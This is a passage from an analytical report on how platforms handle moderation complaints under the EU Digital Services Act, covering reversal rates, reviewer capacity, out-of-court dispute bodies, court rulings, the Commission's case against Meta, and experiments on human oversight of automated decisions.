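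Moderators who see only the complaints the software refuses also can't tell whether it reverses decisions too readily. Spammers might learn which phrases in a complaint get their posts restored, and the moderators would never see the successful attempts. Griffin and Stallman warn that people may manipulate the complaint system, and they want platforms to monitor it for abuse. A platform could reduce both risks by checking a sample of reversals and having a person review every complaint that could lead to the removal of somebody else's post.

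## How moderation complaints are decided in practice

In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms in the EU wholly or partly reversed about 17.7 million of their own moderation decisions after users complained. The count comes from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post that adds up the platforms' first harmonised reports. The reversals make up 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes the platforms disclosed.

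| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram together | 15.3 million | about 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

The closest official figure is in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. This is well below the blog's 39.1%, possibly because the Commission counts appeals with no published outcome. Google Search doesn't publish outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints, and adding these alone to the blog's total lowers its rate by 11 percentage points to 28%, which is roughly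 consistent with the Commission's figure.

Platforms can also revise their reports, as Snap did when it replaced its original report for this period with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) after about a month. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists many reports for the first half of 2026 that platforms published that August, but nobody seems to have added up the complaints in them yet.

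YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate needs particular caution. In the previous half-year, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube received 2.2 million complaints, including those about advertisements, and reversed its original decision in 40% of the cases it resolved. By the blog's count, complaints then more than tripled while reversals fell from about 870,000 to about 670,000. YouTube's reviewers may have become much stricter, or Google may have started counting something it had left out before, since the Commission's new reporting templates took effect between the two periods.

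### How long a person would need

If a person reviewed every complaint, platforms would need about 830 full-time reviewers to handle 45.3 million complaints in half a year at one minute each. They would need about 4,150 at five minutes each and about 16,600 at 20 minutes. These estimates assume that a reviewer works about 910 hours in half a year (26 weeks of 35 hours).

TikTok would have needed about 280 reviewers to handle its share of complaints at one minute each, or 1,410 at five minutes each. Based on figures in Shopifreaks, it had roughly 3,670 moderators for the EU at the time. If all of them had worked only on complaints, they could have spent 13 minutes on each. YouTube would have needed about 130 reviewers at one minute per complaint, or 640 at five. It had over 8,600 moderators in June 2025, though they cover the whole world.

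Moderators have other work, but at TikTok software does most of it. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. That leaves about 6 million removals that involved a person, compared with 15.4 million complaints in the half-year before. If a person had read every complaint, moderators would have handled far more complaints than removals. (They also look at posts and decide to leave them up, which these figures don't include.)

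Scale is therefore not a good reason for the largest companies to keep people out of individual complaints. They have enough staff to look briefly at each one, though TikTok's present staff couldn't spend 20 minutes on each. The arithmetic doesn't show whether anybody actually looked. Nor does it settle whether Article 20 requires a person to be involved in every complaint or only to supervise the system. It also assumes that any reviewer can handle any complaint, but reviewers need to understand the language of the post.

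Google Maps illustrates the language problem. It received 2.2 million complaints in the first half of 2025, not counting those about advertisements. Google listed no Maps moderators for seven EU languages, including Maltese and Irish. It had people check a sample of the software's decisions, and they found that 72% were correct in Maltese and 76% in Irish, compared with 93% in Danish and English. Someone posting in Maltese is therefore more likely to have a good reason to complain, and less likely to reach a reviewer who can read the post in the original. Google says its reviewers sometimes use translation tools, which may be enough for an obvious insult but not for irony.

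### What a reversal can mean

The Commission presents the reversals as evidence that users are exercising their rights, while the blog calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". A platform could also have a high rate for reasons that have little to do with errors or careful review.

In the first half of 2025, users appealed fewer than 0.07% of the automated decisions on Google Shopping, and Google reversed its decision in 71% of the appeals it closed. For every 100,000 decisions, that is at most 70 appeals and about 50 reversals. People choose whether to complain, and a seller who knows that a listing broke the rules has little reason to, so mistakes are probably far more common among appealed decisions than among uncontested ones.

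TikTok's 46.2% doesn't mean that nearly half of its decisions were wrong either. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. If it removed roughly as much content as in the following half-year, those reversals would equal about 7% of its removals. That figure is only a rough guide to its mistakes, because users also complain about closed accounts and refused reports, which don't count as removed uploads, and some users never contest a mistaken removal.

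Users may also give the platform new information when they appeal, and Google says this may lead it to reverse a decision. For example, a marketplace might rightly remove a toy because the seller hasn't provided a safety certificate, then rightly restore it once the seller uploads one. Such cases might explain part of the very high reversal rates at SHEIN and Google Shopping.

New information from users is a less likely explanation for reversals at Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that neither platform lets users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). One objection was that Meta's appeals limit users' ability to explain themselves or add evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding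 that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaching the DSA. If the Commission is right, most reversals at Facebook and Instagram must come from a second look at the same material, which would make them better evidence of the quality of the first decisions than reversals on a marketplace are.

Some platforms expect to reverse many decisions. In early 2025, excluding advertisements, YouTube reversed its original decision in 56% of the complaints it resolved, and most of those reversals concerned restrictions on payments to creators. Google calls this "an expected outcome" and encourages creators to complain if they think the system made a mistake. In effect, YouTube restricts a video's income first and finishes deciding after the creator complains. This protects advertisers, but the creator has to ask for a proper review.

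Finally, software might restore posts without anyone reading the complaint. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 complaints, and each had removed 400 of the posts wrongly. At the first, moderators read every complaint and restore exactly those 400 posts. At the second, software restores the 400 posts about which the classifier was least confident, but only 200 of them had been wrongly removed. Both platforms report a reversal rate of 40%, but the second has rejected 200 valid complaints and restored 200 posts that should have stayed down.

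Low reversal rates are just as ambiguous. Google reversed its decision in only about 7% of complaints in a category that includes closures of whole Google accounts. This may be because many of those accounts belonged to scammers, or because reviewers were reluctant to reopen serious cases. Griffin and Stallman most wanted users to reach a human for these complaints, and an average over millions of payment restrictions and product listings hides them.

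How companies classify complaints also affects what can be learned from the figures. Google puts a complaint under "decision omitted" if the user withdraws it or fixes the problem, and counts it as neither upheld nor reversed. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers 161 appeals by people who disagreed with how Tumblr, the company's blogging platform, had handled their reports. Automattic approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid. The approval rate is zero with or without the invalid appeals, but it isn't clear whether anyone considered the substance of those 159.

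Platforms could publish data that would help to separate these explanations.

| Possible reason for reversals | Data that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers find real mistakes | A second review of a random sample by people who don't know the earlier outcome |
| Users supply new information | A recorded reason for each reversal |
| Software restores posts by itself | Who or what decided, whether a person opened the post, and for how long |
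| The platform restricts first and checks later | Outcomes for each type of restriction |
| The platform changed its rules in between | The version of the rules behind each decision |

The blind second review would be the most useful, because it would also test the complaints that platforms refused. Outside dispute bodies offer a partial substitute. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. People had chosen to pursue those disputes, so they are not a random sample.

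### Trying to complain

Platforms' reports cover only the complaints that users managed to file. As part of its tests of how platforms handle reports of illegal content, HateAid filed 134 internal complaints when platforms refused to remove posts it had reported.

The success rate fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. It dropped from 37.5% to 6% on Facebook, from a third to zero on Instagram, and from 19% to zero on TikTok. Only X stayed about the same, at 18% and then 21%. The numbers for each platform are small (three successes in eight attempts would make 37.5%), so the size of each drop is uncertain. The fall at Meta coincided with the loosening of its content rules in January 2025. That change shouldn't have affected illegal posts, but HateAid found that posts similar to ones Facebook had removed in 2024 now stayed up.

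These results are compatible with the 39.1% average because the two measure different things. HateAid wanted platforms to remove posts, while most complaints come from people who want something restored. Of the complaints YouTube received in early 2025, again excluding advertisements, 483,750 were about action it had taken and only 5,782 were about its refusal to act. The average is therefore almost no guide to how platforms treat someone whose report of a threat they rejected.

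Some people who report content can't complain when a platform leaves it up. HateAid found that YouTube had a complaint procedure for reported videos but not for reported comments, and that X had none for users whose reports under X's own rules it had rejected. If a woman reports a threatening comment under a YouTube video and YouTube leaves it up, she can't file a complaint with YouTube about that decision. YouTube's figures don't include complaints that users had no way to make. A platform's reversal rate can therefore look healthy even if a whole group of users can't complain.

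A user also needs a first decision to complain about. YouTube acknowledged all of HateAid's reports but sent no decision on 48% of them in 2024 and 34% in 2025. TikTok sent no decision in 21% of cases. The period for complaining starts only when the platform sends its decision, so a user who never receives one can be left waiting to complain.

Other obstacles are more ordinary. TikTok acknowledges reports only through in-app notifications, without a reference number, so someone who has reported ten comments can't tell which one an answer refers to. It also limits the reporter's explanation to 400 characters, which leaves little room to explain why a coded insult is illegal. YouTube's form asks people to swear "under penalty of perjury" that their information is accurate. Warnings like this may stop some false reports, but they probably also deter honest people, especially those unsure of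 the law.

When platforms did answer, they were often quick. In 2024 Facebook took more than a week to decide half of the complaints, but in 2025 it decided 94% within three days. X decided 88% within an hour and says that people review all of them. In 2024 TikTok answered 76% of complaints after exactly 30 minutes, an even higher share than the share of first decisions it made after that time. A timer could again be delaying moderators' answers, but the suspicion that software made the decisions is more serious here because software is not allowed to decide complaints alone.

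HateAid has an interest in stronger enforcement, but others also objected to Meta's procedures. According to Slaughter and May, the Irish regulator passed dozens of user complaints to the Commission for its investigation of those procedures. A complaint from HateAid also became part of the proceedings, so the preliminary finding against Meta isn't fully independent support for HateAid's results.

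### Suspensions for unfounded complaints

If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, Article 23 of the DSA requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The same applies to notices of illegal content.

The blog counts 1,654,304 such suspensions over complaints in the second half of 2025 and 438 over notices. YouTube accounts for 1,516,915 (92%) of the suspensions over complaints. The blog concludes that platforms suspend "far more people" for bad appeals than for bad reports.

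That is probably a misreading. In its report for the previous half-year, Google stated that YouTube doesn't restrict users' ability to complain. It gave a figure of 114,362 for advertisements on YouTube, but this was the number of appeals it had suspended or not processed, and one advertiser can file many appeals. The later figure of 1.5 million is 13 times as large and may also be a count of such appeals, in which case the number of people who filed them is unknown. Google Shopping's figure of 40,355 for early 2025 is a count of users.

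Platforms have a reasonable case for this power. Anyone can complain for free, and a scammer could use a script to appeal thousands of times against the removal of the same advertisement. If people had to read each appeal, honest users would wait longer. The scammer might also learn which wording gets an advertisement restored. Google says it acts against users who "intentionally misuse" the process by repeatedly filing unfounded complaints.

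The saving in reviewers' time is smaller than one might expect. Reviewing 1.5 million appeals at one minute each would take about 28 full-time reviewers over half a year, or about 140 at five minutes each, which Google could afford. A better argument against relying on reviewers is that a script can always produce more appeals, so hiring people would never solve the problem.

Google closes the suspended complaints without a person or software assessing them, so it matters how the platform decided that the earlier ones were unfounded. Suppose a classifier keeps mistaking a shop's kitchen knives for weapons. The shop complains about each listing, and hurried reviewers agree with the software five times. The sixth complaint is as justified as the first five, but by then the shop seems to complain without good reason. Large sellers and busy creators also complain more often because platforms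 make more decisions about them. Platforms reverse the original decision in well over a third of the complaints they rule on, so filing many complaints is weak evidence of bad faith.

Google Maps instead blocks repeat complaints, so it has no need to suspend anyone. If this means users can complain once about each decision, the rule limits the workload but still lets them contest later decisions.

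## Dispute bodies, courts and regulators as checks on platforms

If the platform rejects the Danish woman's complaint about her removed comment, she can ask an independent dispute body to review the decision, but it can't force the platform to follow its findings. A court's ruling would be binding, but few people would sue over one comment. She can also complain to a regulator, which is more likely to investigate how the platform handles complaints in general than to get her comment back.

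### How a dispute body works

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a moderation dispute to a certified out-of-court body. A national regulator certifies a body if it is independent, has the necessary expertise and follows clear and fair rules of procedure. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine such bodies in eight member states. (Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice.)

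Users pay a dispute body nothing or a nominal fee, and platforms cover the costs. The body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to carry out its decision.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the procedure at one of the busiest bodies, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest.

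1. The user fills in an online form. The Centre reviews content in most EU languages, but the form must be in one of seven, and Danish isn't among them.
2. Staff check whether the Centre covers the dispute. It doesn't take cases about copyright or hacked accounts, for example.
3. The Centre asks the platform for the post. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. If the post is still online, staff can instead look at it through the user's link.
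4. Reviewers who have the post decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account.

The last step limits what the Centre can do for the Danish woman. If the platform bans a slur even in quotations, she may well lose, because the Centre doesn't rule on whether content is legal. For this reason, HateAid sent only two of its 50 disputes to the Centre and took the others to bodies that also consider the law.

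The Centre's decisions took 65 days on average, which is slow for a comment on the news.

### Winning by default

Platforms reported 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Dispute bodies ruled on 7,770 and found against the platform in 6,641, or 85.5%. In many of these cases the dispute body probably never saw the post, so the rate may overstate how often the platforms' own reviewers were wrong.

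Appeals Centre Europe separates the two kinds of decision in its figures for April 2025 to March 2026.

| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share against the platform | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Roughly 5,000 |
| A removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A post the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
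| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

(The default figures for suspended accounts and removed posts are estimates from the Centre's totals.)

Counting the default decisions as losses for the platform raises the overall rate from 59% to 88%, which is close to the blog's 85.5%. User Rights has the same problem. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to send the material, it made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

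Deciding by default is sensible because a platform could otherwise win by staying silent, but it gives the user very little. Nobody has judged whether the post broke the rules, so the platform can ignore the result without contradicting anyone's reasoning. The Centre reports that frustrated users write to it every week.

Default decisions are most common in disputes over suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of them. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, or send only the user's profile description. Some platforms argue that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, but the Centre disagrees.

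Some of the difficulty may be technical. Eder and colleagues note that moderation records can be scattered across a platform's systems, and RTR, the Austrian body, reported that a complex process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. But a platform that suspends someone for a particular post should be able to find that post, because the DSA requires it to tell the user which facts it relied on.

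YouTube has improved somewhat. In the period covered by the Centre's first report, YouTube sent nothing to the Centre, which could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. In the later period, the Centre reviewed 227 cases of content that YouTube had left up. YouTube still says comments fall outside the DSA, which may explain why HateAid couldn't find a complaint procedure for them.

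### Who brings the cases

Even the 59% comes from a selected group of cases, some chosen by specialists. Three organisations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the 2,907 disputes in which the Centre saw the content. They won 68% of their cases. Without those cases, the overall rate would be about 54%.

The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its disputes. Most of the disputes were about posts in Slovak that had got past the platforms' filters or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all. Random samples can miss problems in smaller languages, so digiQ's deliberate search may be better at finding this weakness, though it can't show how common it is.

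The Centre's rate of disagreement with platforms also varied by subject. About half of the decisions after review concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases, but in only 31% of cases about misinformation that platforms had left up. The overall rate could therefore change just because different organisations started sending cases.

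The results also call for caution because dispute bodies depend on case fees for income. If users can pick the body, one that often rules for them will attract more cases. The law requires these bodies to be independent, and the Centre upheld 1,193 platform decisions, so it doesn't agree with every user. But an occasional check by people who don't gain from a higher caseload would make the results more convincing.

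### What platforms do with the decisions

Eder and colleagues report two measures from User Rights, a dispute body. The first is how often the platform ends up treating the content as the body thinks it should, including cases where the body agreed with the platform's original decision. The second is how often users get what they asked for.

Suppose a body reviews 100 of a platform's decisions, agrees with 40 and rules against 60, and the platform carries out 30 of those 60 rulings. The first measure is then 70% and the second is 30%.

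| Platform | Outcome matches the body's view | User gets what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | Not given | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | About 13% | Below 7% |

These figures come from a body that wants platforms to follow its decisions, but the difference between TikTok and Meta is too large to dismiss. TikTok shows that a large platform can work with dispute bodies.

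A platform can also reverse its decision as soon as it learns of the dispute. This happened in 35.8% of the cases that User Rights completed, though the share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. A quick reversal helps the person concerned, but a high rate suggests that the platform could have corrected the mistake during its own complaint process.

Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent data on what happens after its decisions. It knows of some successes, such as a Czech photographer's artistic nude that Meta restored about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. The nipples in the image were blurred, as Meta's rules required. In the roughly 1,000 cases from the three organisations, however, the Centre knows of only "a handful" in which platforms carried out its decision. In the rest, platforms rejected the decision or didn't respond.

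HateAid got content removed in 34% of the cases it took to dispute bodies, but platforms didn't carry out 35% of the decisions it received. Some dispute bodies left cases undecided for months. HateAid also used reports and internal complaints, but only 57% of the content it had reported came down during the project.

### What courts have ordered

Unlike dispute bodies, courts can order a platform to restore a post or explain its decision. In July 2021, before the DSA existed, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for two users whose posts Facebook had removed as hate speech. The court accepted that Facebook could ban some lawful speech, but held that its terms had to commit it to telling users about a removal, giving the reason, letting them respond and then making a new decision. Facebook's terms didn't do this, so the removals had no valid basis and the court ordered Facebook to restore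 the posts.

In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher whose account X had made harder to find. It held that X had broken the DSA by not properly explaining the restriction or giving him an effective point of contact. Article 12 of the DSA lets users choose a means of communication that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, so the ruling on contact comes close to a right to a human answer. In a parallel case, the court held that the restriction was an automated decision that significantly affected him under Article 22 of the GDPR, and that X owed him information about it.

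The German ruling affected far more people than the two users because it concerned terms that applied to everyone. Other users can cite the Dutch case, but each would still have to bring a claim. Neither ruling settles whether Article 20 of the DSA requires a person to read every complaint.

Eder and colleagues suggest that a well-reasoned decision from a dispute body could help users decide whether to sue, encouraging those with strong cases and saving others from paying for hopeless ones. Default decisions do not contain such reasoning.

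### Regulators and Meta's appeal form

National regulators receive many complaints but often have to pass them on. According to PPC Land's *Germany's DSA enforcer*, Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025 and opened 26 proceedings. It sent 237 complaints to Ireland, where the largest platforms have their European headquarters. PPC Land calls the 26 proceedings a conversion rate of 1.3%, but one proceeding can deal with a fault that many people have complained about. The regulator reports that its investigations focused on poor handling of notices, statements of reasons and internal complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

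The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and opened its case against Meta on 30 April 2024. Officials told heise online that by October 2025 the Commission had "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms (*EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*). That month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals gave users too little room to explain themselves.

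Meta denied the breach and gives a different account on its page *Adding Context to User Appeals*. In 2021 the Oversight Board, a panel Meta created to review some of its decisions, overturned the removal of a comment that quoted denials of the Armenian genocide. Most of the panel thought the comment condemned hatred, much as the Danish woman's did. On the Board's recommendation, Meta agreed to let users say that an exception applied to their post, and later added a feature for giving context. Perhaps the feature wasn't available in all appeals, or didn't let users say enough. The Commission never had to resolve the question in a final decision.

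Instead, on 30 November 2026, it accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, Meta will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files. People will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks rather than 11 to 20, and Meta will separate those reports more clearly from reports of content that breaks its own rules. It has four months to make the changes.

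Meta said the changes followed constructive discussions and would make reporting easier and appeals more detailed, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. It also said it had for years offered tools to protect users and their freedom of expression. The Commission imposed no fine, but Meta could still face a penalty if it doesn't keep its commitments. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* estimated that the maximum fine, 6% of worldwide turnover, could have exceeded €12 billion. Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

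In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA over its advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading account verification. The fine did not concern complaints. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the failings on transparency and data access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

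### Whether outside review changes the mass of decisions

Dispute bodies could influence millions of decisions while hearing only a small share of them if platforms feared losing, but the financial threat is currently weak. If a platform received 1 million complaints in half a year, having a person spend one more minute on each would take about 16,700 hours and cost around €333,000 at €20 an hour. If one in every 3,000 complaints led to a dispute, the platform would face about 333 disputes. At an assumed €100 each, these would cost it about €33,000, so careless review would be cheaper even if the platform lost every dispute.

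Ten times as many disputes would make the two costs equal. Growth on that scale may be possible. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, though it had begun accepting disputes about Instagram and account suspensions during that time. But platforms have little reason to advertise a service that costs them money. In July 2025, the Centre's network of dispute bodies asked TikTok to make it easier for users to learn about these bodies. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but hasn't answered a follow-up sent in December.

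A platform could also learn from the cases it loses, for example by correcting a classifier that misreads quoted insults. The DSA lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions among the measures very large platforms can take to reduce systemic risks. Eder and colleagues recommend that platforms learn from these decisions, but give no example of one that changed its software after losing a dispute. Without such evidence, it seems likely that dispute bodies mostly correct individual cases, though they rarely do so at Meta.

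The Commission has much greater reach. At the late-2025 rate, one change to the appeal form on Facebook and Instagram affects about 30 million complaints a year. But the case took two years and seven months from its opening to the commitments, and 13 of those months came after the preliminary finding.

The new text box will let the Danish woman explain that she was quoting an insult to criticise it. None of the published commitments specifies whether a person will read her explanation, or how long that person will have to read it. Meta could receive millions of explanations, use software to draft the replies, and have moderators approve each one in a few seconds.

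## What experiments show about people who check machine decisions

A moderator who approves a drafted reply every few seconds can still change it. Researchers have studied why people in this position stop intervening and what might help them intervene well. Most of the experiments took place outside trading and moderation, so they show how people tend to behave but not how well a particular bank's or platform's staff do their jobs.

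### Why people stop overruling software

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, as an old phenomenon that is well documented in aviation. It attributes the bias to technical, psychological and social causes that can interact. A reviewer who rarely overrules the software doesn't necessarily have this bias, because the software may be right. A platform could test for it by hiding the software's suggestion in a random tenth of cases. If moderators remove 90% of the posts flagged for removal when they see the suggestion but only 70% when they don't, the suggestion is swaying them.

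Even then, somebody has to know which decisions were right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of hiring software whose provider requires the selection rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the minimum. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a manager who accepts the list may be showing either automation bias or reasonable judgment.

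People watching for a signal also miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. The Parliament Magazine suggests that the operator had become complacent, and reports that the car's alert came only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late to prevent it. Missed errors often leave no trace in the records, so to detect this decline a firm would have to plant known errors and see whether staff catch fewer of them late in a shift.

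Too many alerts have a similar effect, known as alert fatigue. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless warnings learns to dismiss the next one without reading it. This may have happened with the 711 warnings at Citigroup. Alert fatigue would show up in a log as people dismissing serious and trivial warnings equally fast.

A time quota limits how long a reviewer can spend on each case. Ben Green, a professor at the Ford School, says in the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that the people who review bans on Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. One sign of this would be review times that bunch just below the quota, especially if reviewers overturn fewer decisions as the queue grows.

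Finally, reviewers may fear blame. A moderator who wrongly overrules the software has made a personal mistake rather than repeated the software's, so agreeing is safer even for a moderator who has doubts. A whole team might therefore reverse fewer decisions after a manager disciplines one member for a bad reversal.

A low override rate fits all these explanations, but they call for different remedies. Hiring more moderators would ease the pressure of a quota, but it wouldn't make moderators less afraid of being blamed.

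### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would protect applicants from discriminatory software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had added up numbers, or on how much money that applicant had returned to a lender in an experimental game.

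About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from "generic" software that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants who saw recommendations which software produced them, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

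The warning didn't make participants more sceptical, since they followed both kinds of software equally. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software, but they earned no more than the people who decided alone.

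The software still changed who got chosen. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair software this preference disappeared, and with the generic software it turned into discrimination against women. Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement fits that description, but it didn't make the participants good overseers, because they rejected a lot of useful advice and still let the software's bias affect their choices.

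In follow-up interviews, 13 participants gave some reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers such guidance and data on their own performance, and monitoring outcomes. These recommendations are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

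### When disagreeing takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Each worker checked ten figures, and the last seven counted towards the results.

Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They made fewer corrections than the others and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, though this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall.

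Four of the seven figures were wrong, a far higher share than a moderator or trader would normally see. If errors had been rare, the workers would have had many more chances to reject correct figures, and a little extra effort before disagreeing might have improved the results.

People caught 82% of wrong digits and similar slips and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that people without special training are least reliable in ambiguous cases. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in such cases. That may be true of an experienced loan officer, but a moderator who doesn't know the platform's policy on quoted insults might do no better than the people in the experiment.

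Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect, perhaps because the bonus was too small or because the workers were already doing their best. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't show that making staff more suspicious would produce the same result.

### Where people improved the result

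Evidence from other experiments is also mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities. In another, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI gave them a wrong answer. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of human, automated and combined hiring decisions.

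Sterz and colleagues point out that operators have caught machine errors in some real cases. In one well-known example, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They also had other information about each family, a big advantage over a trader who sees one piece of a larger order or a moderator who sees one comment.

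People may also do better if they form a view before the software gives its own. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), 893 participants wrote notes adding context to social media posts, then could revise their notes using feedback from software. Another 1,354 people rated the notes before and after revision. The paper concludes that the feedback can improve moderation. However, the software in this study reviewed people's work, while most moderation rules have people review the software's decisions.

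### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Governments often justify a flawed algorithm by promising that a person can overrule it. If people can't reliably spot the algorithm's mistakes, the promise gives no real protection but makes the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software supplier can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the problem.

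The argument depends partly on what would happen without the promise of human review. A government might decide not to use an algorithm to assess benefit claims, but TikTok will not stop using software to moderate videos, and nobody expects brokers to go back to entering every child order by hand. In these fields, the greater danger is that human review becomes an excuse for weak automatic controls. For example, Citigroup's London desk had a warning that a trader could dismiss, while its New York desk had a hard limit.

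Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and put the plan to public review. Walter (2023) similarly argues for using human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm. A trading firm could test its monitors by running a drill in which an algorithm starts sending duplicate orders and measuring how long staff take to stop it.

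The reply to Green is that better working conditions can restore some of the protection human oversight is meant to provide. He accepts that training, written reasons and software that makes people think before they agree may partly help. Sterz and colleagues report that training people and showing them the software's level of confidence help inconsistently.

The evidence for limiting workloads is fairly weak. In Beck and colleagues' fuller analysis, people who spent more time on the task were more accurate, but they chose how much time to spend, and they also rejected more correct figures. Nobody tested whether giving everyone more time would help.

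*Venire* (2024) tested a tool that predicts which cases moderators of online communities will disagree about and sends those cases to a panel. Moderators who used it on real cases resolved the difficult ones more confidently. That doesn't mean their decisions were more accurate, but with a panel, no single moderator has to take all the blame for overruling the software.

### When errors are rare

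Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are wrong. She catches half of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions. She therefore fixes 5 errors and creates about 20 new ones (2% of 990), which raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to about 25.

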